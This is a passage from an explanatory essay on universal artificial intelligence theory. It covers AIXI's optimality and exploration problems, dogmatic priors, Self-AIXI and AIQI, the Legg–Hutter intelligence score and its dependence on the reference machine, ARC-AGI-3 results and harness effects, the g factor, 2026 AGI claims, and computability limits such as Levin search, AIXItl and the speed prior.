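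Pareto-optimality seems more objective, since it involves no weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is too, even one that always takes the same action. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment can then be constructed that produces this history and afterwards gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's next action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The policy does better than its rival there, so the rival does not Pareto-dominate it.

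The self-optimising property is much stronger. If some policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then an AIXI-style agent whose mixture covers that class is provably self-optimising too. One such class is the ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent.

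The proof for that class requires the agent's horizon to grow without limit. In the two-arm example, a growing horizon eventually makes even an unlikely arm worth trying, but a fixed horizon may not. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) caution in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that there may be no widely recognised class of environments with self-optimising policies under geometric discounting.

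One guarantee from Solomonoff's theory carries over to AIXI in full. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. It therefore learns what its own policy leads to, but not necessarily what would happen if it behaved differently.

### Priors that lock the agent in

Leike and Hutter used this gap to construct universal priors that make AIXI behave badly. Their "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as always taking the bus. The prior includes an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment has weight 1/2, and ξ has weight ε/2, where ε is small.

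While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If ε is 0.01, the agent stays 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to permanent misery. Disobeying is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. So AIXI obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even if some other policy would earn close to 1.

A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The first m bits of every program flip some of the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. These bits are random in the prior, so the mixture predicts the same percepts whatever the agent does. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third prior, which stops a time-limited version of AIXI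 from acting at all.

The indifference prior needs an odd machine on which no program is shorter than m bits. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss, because its machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with an interpreter of only about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. Such a change of machine could add at most seven bits to a predictor's total log loss. But it can determine every action an agent takes, because the prior's false predictions are about what would happen if the agent disobeyed, and the agent never tests them.

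This is why AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, yet a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. The prior makes AIXI expect later punishment if it departs from the policy, so it only works if the agent values future reward. With a horizon of a single step, AIXI predicts well.

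Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine. That seems right, although their proofs show only that bad priors exist, not that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would produce one. The planning is not at fault, because someone with good reason to be 99 per cent sure of eternal punishment for disobeying would be wise to obey.

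Nobody has a principled way to exclude such priors. Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal machines by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution meant to single them out turned out not to exist. Requiring short interpreters to and from some trusted machine still leaves the problem of choosing that machine.

### What no deterministic agent can guarantee

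Hutter conjectured that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) then proved that if the discounting is computable, no deterministic policy (one that gives exactly one action for each history) is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

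The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, an agent that chooses down six times in a row loses more than a quarter of its remaining value. A policy whose value approaches the optimum therefore never does this after some step T.

The second environment is identical, except that if the agent presses down six times in a row after step T, the sixth down and every later down give a reward of 1. The policy never does this, so it receives the same percepts as before and still earns at most 0.5. An agent that always pressed down would have a value of about 0.77, so the policy's shortfall never drops below 0.27.

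An agent can avoid this trap only by exploring forever, but then it keeps losing reward by exploring. Weak asymptotic optimality allows this if the explorations become rare. But no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because for any such policy one can build a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. This resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors.

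The other result concerns agents that look further ahead as they get older. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. In some environments, an agent at step t can then find a larger reward only by taking t exploratory actions in a row. To find every such reward, it would have to spend a fixed share of its life exploring, so its average shortfall would not go to zero. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is therefore even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, although a growing horizon helps in ergodic ones.

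### The price of exploring more

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found an incomputable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. It usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step k, with probability 1/k, it starts a burst of about log k random actions. In a million steps it starts about 14 bursts on average, and the later ones last roughly 14 actions. The bursts have to lengthen because single random actions would miss rewards that require a longer sequence of actions.

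Thompson sampling is a more elegant remedy. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for about one effective horizon, then draws again. In the two-arm example with p = 1/1000, it would try the risky arm after about a thousand draws on average, while the Bayes-optimal agent would never try it. Thompson sampling would probably also overcome a dogmatic prior, since about one draw in a hundred would come from the ordinary mixture.

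*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling's expected shortfall in value goes to zero in every environment of the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives Thompson sampling as its example of an exploration method that alleviates AIXI's problem.

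The loss comes from traps, which are situations the agent can't leave. Imagine two doors, one leading to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a room that gives 0 forever, with no clue which is which. A policy that picks the left door loses everything if the good room is on the right, and tossing a coin loses half on average in either case. Regret is how much less reward an agent collects than the best policy would have collected from the start. In this example, every policy's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two cases. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, but they have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

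The asymptotic notions of optimality do not penalise this damage, because once an agent is in the bad room every action is equally good, so anything it does there counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could satisfy their definitions by entering such a "hell", and they think this problem is unavoidable when environments contain traps.

BayesExp combines AIXI's policy with phases of deliberate exploration and is weakly asymptotically optimal. According to Leike and Hutter, it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A later agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal. The impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because it decides at random when to explore, so no one can fix in advance a step T after which it stops exploring. Catt and colleagues note that agents with such strong guarantees are certain to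 die, because they eventually try anything that could kill them.

AIXI's reluctance to explore therefore seems like a defect in the gambling example but prudent in a world where some mistakes are fatal. Catt and colleagues consider Bayes-optimality the best available criterion despite its problems. That view is defensible if the prior is sensible, but under this criterion the agent's safety and success both depend on a prior that the theory doesn't supply.

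### Self-AIXI: predicting actions instead of planning them

AIXI's planning also takes an enormous amount of computation. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, it must consider 4^20, or about a trillion, futures to look 20 steps ahead, and it repeats this after every step. Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace most of this planning with prediction.

Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It treats its own past actions as data about which policy it is following. To evaluate an action, it calculates the expected reward from taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest result, so it maximises only over the current action, not over later ones. It then updates ζ on the chosen action, so the next evaluation assumes slightly better behaviour. MuZero, a game-playing system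 from DeepMind, similarly trains its policy to predict the moves its search finds.

Self-AIXI can fail to explore, as the two-arm example shows. Suppose ζ predicts that from the next step on the agent will pull arms at random, whatever it has seen. Later rewards then average 0.4 per step whichever arm it pulls now, so only the immediate reward matters, which is 0.5 for the safe arm and 0.3 for the other. Self-AIXI takes the safe arm however long its horizon is, because it doesn't expect to use anything it would learn from the other arm. It explores only when ζ gives enough weight to policies that respond to evidence.

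Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The second, which they call being sensible off-policy, limits how much worse the agent may become after departing from its usual behaviour. For γ = 0.95, its expected shortfall one step after the worst departure must be less than about 1.05 times its shortfall on its usual path. They conjectured that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases.

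Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report Cole Wyeth's criticism that this proof's assumptions are unjustified. They removed the need for the second assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. The modified agent comes within a small distance of the best possible value, but never quite reaches it because the random actions continue. It still needs a class of policies that contains its own. In experiments by Catt and colleagues with approximate versions, Self-AIXI outscored AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

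### AIQI: predicting returns without a world model

Self-AIXI still has to learn how its environment works. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the system learns how good its actions are without predicting what the environment will do. Nobody knew whether a model-free agent could come close to optimal in general environments until Kim and Lee introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI).

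AIQI chooses actions by predicting returns, without planning or simulating any future. The return at a step is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, which AIQI rounds down to one of M levels. For each action, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to estimate the average return that would follow. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

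Returns arrive late, because the return at step t includes rewards that the agent hasn't yet received. AIQI therefore runs N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H. Each takes as input the full history of actions and percepts, but with past returns inserted only at every Nth step. For example, if H is 3 and N is 4, the predictor used at step 13 receives the returns for steps 1, 5 and 9. The last of these covers the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, all of which the agent already has.

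Kim and Lee's main theorem is that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. With probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, for any positive ε the designer chooses in advance. To guarantee ε = 0.1 with γ = 0.95, the theorem requires a return over about 149 steps, 2,000 levels, 226 predictors and a random choice at no more than one step in 2,000.

The proof begins with dominance, as Solomonoff's does, and shows that AIQI's return predictions become accurate along its own history. Because AIQI tries every action with at least some small probability, the predictions also become accurate for short action sequences it rarely chooses. AIQI then takes nearly the best action, given how it will behave afterwards. If changing any single action in the next L steps would help only a little, the total shortfall is at most γ^L plus the discounted sum of the small one-step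 losses. Both terms are small for suitable settings.

This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, because AIQI acts partly at random and its guarantee allows a gap of ε instead of zero. In the up-and-down environment, it will eventually press down six times in a row by accident and discover the prize. But with the settings above, each accidental down has a probability of 1 in 4,000, so six in a row would take about 4 × 10^21 steps on average. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns within any useful time.

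The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, which means that each mixture must contain the correct return-predictor. Such mixtures are not easy to construct, because the returns depend on AIQI's own actions, which depend on its predictors, so the correct predictor depends on the mixture that must contain it. Kim and Lee suggest using reflective oracles, a mathematical device that also handles several agents predicting one another, to construct suitable mixtures. The assumption also limits the sense in which AIQI is "model-free". AIQI never represents its environment explicitly, but its class of predictors must include one that correctly predicts all the relevant consequences.

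Kim and Lee also compared a computable approximation of AIQI with a similar approximation of AIXI on a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a small grid world. AIQI's approximation did better on all three within the same limited computing time. AIXI's approximation can play these games optimally, but needs far more computation.

Unlike AIXI, AIQI isn't self-optimising in every class of environments that permits it, because it learns the value of actions under whatever policy produced its data. Kim and Lee prove this with a task divided into short episodes, with a reward only at the last step of each. An agent that chooses action 1 throughout an episode receives a reward of 1. An agent that starts with action 1 but later deviates receives nothing, and one that starts with any other action receives a small reward, say 0.2.

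Now suppose the data come from a policy that, after starting with action 1, completes the sequence only one time in ten. In these data, starting with action 1 earns 0.1 on average and starting with anything else earns 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly and so avoids action 1, although always choosing it would earn five times as much as avoiding it. An agent that models the environment can learn the reward rule from the same data and work out that it should always choose action 1.

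## Can general intelligence be measured by one number?

Legg and Hutter turn their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a single number. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and V(π, μ) is the value that agent π achieves there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score has no discount factor, because Legg and Hutter wanted one definition and not a different one for every γ. Instead, they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

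The choice of weights needs the most defense. Like the priors on infinitely many hypotheses, the weights can't all be equal. Legg and Hutter give more complex environments less weight because they consider using Occam's razor part of intelligence. Many intelligence tests are based on the same assumption. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, people choose the shape that continues a pattern, and the correct answer is the one that follows from the simplest rule.

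Preferring simple explanations works better on average, but it can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes". This time, the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

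They also distinguish complexity from difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. The weights depend on complexity because a learner applies Occam's razor to hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including the parts that don't affect reward.

Simple agents rank in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that tracks which action brings the most reward after each observation does better, and one that also remembers the previous step can learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that rewards it. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better still. Deep Blue ranks below the simple statistical learner because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, provided its prior and the score use the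 same reference machine.

### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B, and we measure complexity on two reference machines, U and W.

| Environment | A's value | B's value | K on machine U | K on machine W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

On U the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, which gives

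A: 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.253

B: 0.5/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.266

On W the weights are 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32, and the scores are 0.466 for A and 0.334 for B. So B is more intelligent on U and A is more intelligent on W, although the agents are the same and no complexity has changed by more than one bit. The invariance theorem limits how much complexities can change, but a change of one bit doubles or halves a weight.

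The choice of machine can determine which agent scores highest. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that we can pick a machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its value in any single environment. For example, suppose a machine runs a game of chess unless its program begins with twenty 1s, in which case it behaves normally. All the other environments then have a combined weight below one millionth, and Deep Blue ranks near the top.

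Every policy is Pareto-optimal, so if two agents differ in value in any environment, each beats the other in some computable environment. On a universal Turing machine that gives nearly all the weight to one of these environments, the agent that wins there scores higher. The ranking of two such agents therefore depends on the choice of machine, and Leike and Hutter call the Legg-Hutter score "entirely subjective".

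That verdict is perhaps a little harsh, because once people agree on a machine, an agent's score is a fact about the agent. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but they had no theorem to support this, and they still listed objectivity among the score's virtues.

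### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Similarly, any rule for predicting the third bit of a three-bit sequence from the first two is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. Bruce Edmonds, among others, concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

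Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their score doesn't have. The reply is correct, but it means that one agent can outscore another on average only because some environments count for more. Someone who rejects the weights therefore has no reason to accept the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes roughly this position. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

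### Tests that a computer can run

Because K is not computable, nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg and Hutter compare the score with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. No one can check for every regularity, so practical tests check for as many as possible.

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already built a usable test, the C-test, in 1998. It replaces K with a measure that a computer can calculate because it also counts a program's running time. In one question, the test-taker has to find the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The sequence has a complexity of 12 on the test's measure. People who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. But the C-test can't measure exploration, because nothing the test-taker does changes the letters.

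*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) discusses later interactive tests, including one that Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed in 2010 for any kind of agent, even extraterrestrial life. In a related experiment, people and programs looked for rewards in worlds of three, six or nine states. The people did no better than a simple learning program that stores its estimates in a table. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds were too random for human abilities to help, in which case the result reflects the choice of environments more than the abilities of the people tested.

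Legg and Veness approximated the Legg–Hutter score and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random output. The test generates BF programs at random and treats each one as an environment. At every step, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over many programs.

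This method avoids computing K, because random sampling produces short programs more often, as in Solomonoff's coin-flip definition of the prior. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, one that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The choice of episode length can therefore also change the ranking.

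The agents ranked in much the same order when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the positions of reward and observation. But these were small changes to one machine, and the researchers call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the measure's most worrying problem. For example, a machine based on the programming language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists. Legg and Veness would prefer a machine that resembles the real world, but such a machine is much harder to build.

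*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine the Legg–Hutter score, although nearly all environments are more complex. That probably overstates the problem, because each added bit halves an environment's weight but can nearly double the number of environments. Still, the score is biased towards simple environments. In the AIQ sample, almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found the very shortest programs uninteresting, but by a length of thirty symbols there were many they could not understand.

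### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task isn't evidence of intelligence if the designers built in the solution or the system had unlimited practice.

Legg and Hutter's view differs sharply from Chollet's on the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, however absurd its design. On Chollet's view it would have almost no intelligence, because it never has to learn anything.

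Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weighting terms, the formula averages the following ratio over the tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are how much of the solution the system had from the start, and experience is how much relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task of difficulty 0.6. One had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 2. The other had 0.3 of each, so its ratio is 1 and it counts as half as intelligent on this task. All three quantities depend on program length, so the exact measure is incomputable too, and someone still has to choose the range of tasks.

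In Chollet's practical test, now called ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, has since published two harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal.

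The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the test compares an AI with the second-best of ten first-time human players. For each level, the test divides the number of actions that player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the player took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1 per cent. The AI gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the player.

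When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning state between moves and condenses long histories.

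The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, far above its best result in the standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software written for the benchmark as unfair but accepts general settings that are available to every user.

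The table compares each model's score in the standard harness with its highest score on ARC Prize's results page. The standard-harness score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's analysis of that model, and the other three come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
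| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the highest scores. As with the reference machines, the ranking depends on a choice that must be made before measuring. The standard harness compares models more fairly, under identical conditions, while the adapter is closer to how people would use them.

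With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the games' levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

However, the score counts only actions taken during the test, whereas Chollet's formula also counts priors and earlier experience. A model may have learned from a huge number of similar games during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This makes a high ARC-AGI-3 score weaker evidence of learning from scratch, though it doesn't show that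 Anthropic trained for the test.

The competition for ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the grid puzzles, gives some evidence about systems with fewer priors. The winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, but many entrants started from models that had already learned a great deal. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. That is far below the winning score, but it might be more impressive by Chollet's measure.

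### What the g factor measures

Psychologists have used a single number to measure human intelligence for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The same holds for tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. A statistical method called factor analysis can summarise these correlations in one general factor, known as g. IQ tests measure g fairly well, and their scores help to predict academic success.

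But g describes differences between people, not a mechanism inside each of them. Suppose a company sells three AI systems, each made of two unconnected programs, one for arithmetic and one for vocabulary. It spent little on both programs in the cheapest system, more in the next, and most in the best. Arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate strongly across the three systems, so there is a strong general factor, yet no part of any system does both jobs. Conversely, a thousand identical copies of a machine that could learn anything would have no g, because their scores would not differ.

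Human g might have a similar explanation. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it could arise without a single underlying cause if separate abilities help one another develop. A correlation found in people also may not hold for machines. On ARC Prize's results page, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9 and 81.7 per cent) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4 and 2.6 per cent), although different harnesses may explain part of that gap.

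For this reason Legg and Hutter doubt that human IQ tests are suitable for machines. The tests assume that the test-taker isn't just a collection of programs written for IQ questions. That is safe to assume about a person, but a machine could be such a collection, and it could get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless for anything else. An IQ also ranks a person against other people, and a similar ranking of machines would soon be out of date because the population of machines changes every few months.

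*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in March 2026, proposes measuring a profile of ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would test each faculty separately and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults.

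A profile of ten faculties can reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. But if one system remembers better and another reasons better, the profile doesn't determine which is more intelligent overall. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each faculty counts. This is the same problem as weighting environments, except that there are ten faculties to weight instead of infinitely many environments.

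### Has AGI arrived?

These differences became a public dispute in September 2026. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted.

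The Legg–Hutter score can't be used to decide whether a system is an AGI, because it is a continuous scale with no point at which AGI begins. Nobody knows how people would score on it either. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

ARC Prize does set a threshold for AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets the efficiency condition in the games of ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is AGI, because the games are small, have fixed goals and always respond in the same way to the same action. The foundation had already said when it launched the test that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can create new ideas.

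A natural threshold for the ten faculties would be the level of a typical adult in each, so a single serious weakness would rule a system out. Other criteria are more lenient. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. If AGI means performing about as well as one person on most cognitive tasks, some weaknesses are also acceptable. Brockman's claim is most plausible under this kind of definition, but a high score on one benchmark can't establish it.

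The parties also have to agree on which system they are judging. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra helped formalise and verify it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it alone.

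## What remains of the theory when computing power is finite?

Hutter designed AIXI to study how much an agent can learn from its data separately from how long its calculations take. Encryption shows how much calculation time matters. The RSA cipher scrambles a message using a public number that is the product of two secret primes. A short program can recover the message by trying every possible factor, so AIXI, which has no penalty for running time, would need very little data to learn to decrypt. On a real computer, that program would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. Computer science therefore adds to the theory both the limits on what any program can compute and the time and memory needed to compute the rest.

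### Computable in the limit

A function is computable in the limit if some program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the correct one. For example, to answer whether a given program ever halts, we can start with "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, but we can never be sure that a "no" is final.

Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a definition of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. Solomonoff's forecasts meet this condition, but AIXI's original definition for an infinite future doesn't on some reference machines.

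Ties between actions are one problem. If two actions are worth exactly the same, a program may estimate them at 0.51 and 0.49, then at 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, so its recommendation never settles. An agent can avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The margin can shrink towards zero over time.

The other reason is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing forever, the original definition prefers the second. Leike and Hutter instead count every expected reward, which sensibly favors the first action and also makes the calculation easier. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so a program can approximate it from below.

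The table gives an upper bound on how hard each agent is to compute. "One level higher" means that limit computation isn't known to be enough, but would be if the computer also had an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given program halts. Each further level needs a stronger oracle.

| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
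| AIXI, counting every expected reward | One level higher | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Two levels higher | One level higher |

No reference machine makes AIXI computable. If AIXI were computable, a program could simulate it and run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would have some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the reward it expects from following that policy would eventually fall below w. But the expected reward from deviating would be at least w, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

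### Trying every program

Limit computability does not bound running time, but Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, does. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. In phase i, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps and checks any answer. Each extra bit halves the time a program gets in that phase. If no program is the beginning of another, the whole phase takes at most 2^i steps.

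If a program of ℓ bits would find and check the answer in t steps, the search succeeds no later than the first phase i for which 2^i is at least t × 2^ℓ. The phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × t × 2^ℓ steps in total. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about 4 billion steps, or a few seconds on a computer that does a billion steps per second. For a 50-bit program that needs the same number of steps, it is more than a century. The factor 4 × 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in computer science terms Levin search is as fast as any method, up to a constant. In practice, the constant makes it useless for all but very short programs.

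Hutter's AIXItl applies the same kind of exhaustive search to agents. It considers all programs up to length l that choose an action within t steps and estimate the future reward they will earn. It first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length, and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their value in AIXI's mixture. Each time it must act, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimate it can justify is therefore at least as high as that of any program that meets the same conditions.

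The agent needs about t × 2^l steps to choose each action, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number of steps each program may use. For l = 100, 2^l is about 1.27 × 10^30. If t is a billion, a supercomputer that does 10^18 steps per second needs about 40 trillion years to choose one action, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A limit of 100 bits is too short even for the 15-character Python instruction that prints 1,000 alternating bits. Before its first action, the agent must also search for proofs, which takes about 10^307 steps if the proofs may be 1,000 bits long.

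The guarantee is also limited. AIXItl ignores a program that acts well but can't prove a high estimate of its own value. Because AIXItl can switch programs at every step, each program must also be able to continue a plan that another began.

### Charging for time

Another approach is to change the prior. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives low weight to data that take a long time to compute. The simplest version of the idea takes the usual weight of a program ℓ bits long, 2^(−ℓ), and divides it by the program's running time t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. Schmidhuber's own version penalises length more heavily.

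Suppose two programs fit the data equally well. One is 100 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion), and the other is 110 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand). Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter program by 1,024 to 1, while the simple speed prior favours the faster one by about a million to 1.

This prior is computable. If we run all programs for T steps, those that haven't yet printed the data can contribute at most 1/T to the total, because their usual weights add up to no more than 1. So we know how large the error can be, which we never know for Solomonoff's prior. But the probability of a long sequence is usually tiny, and the error has to be even smaller, so the T we need can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

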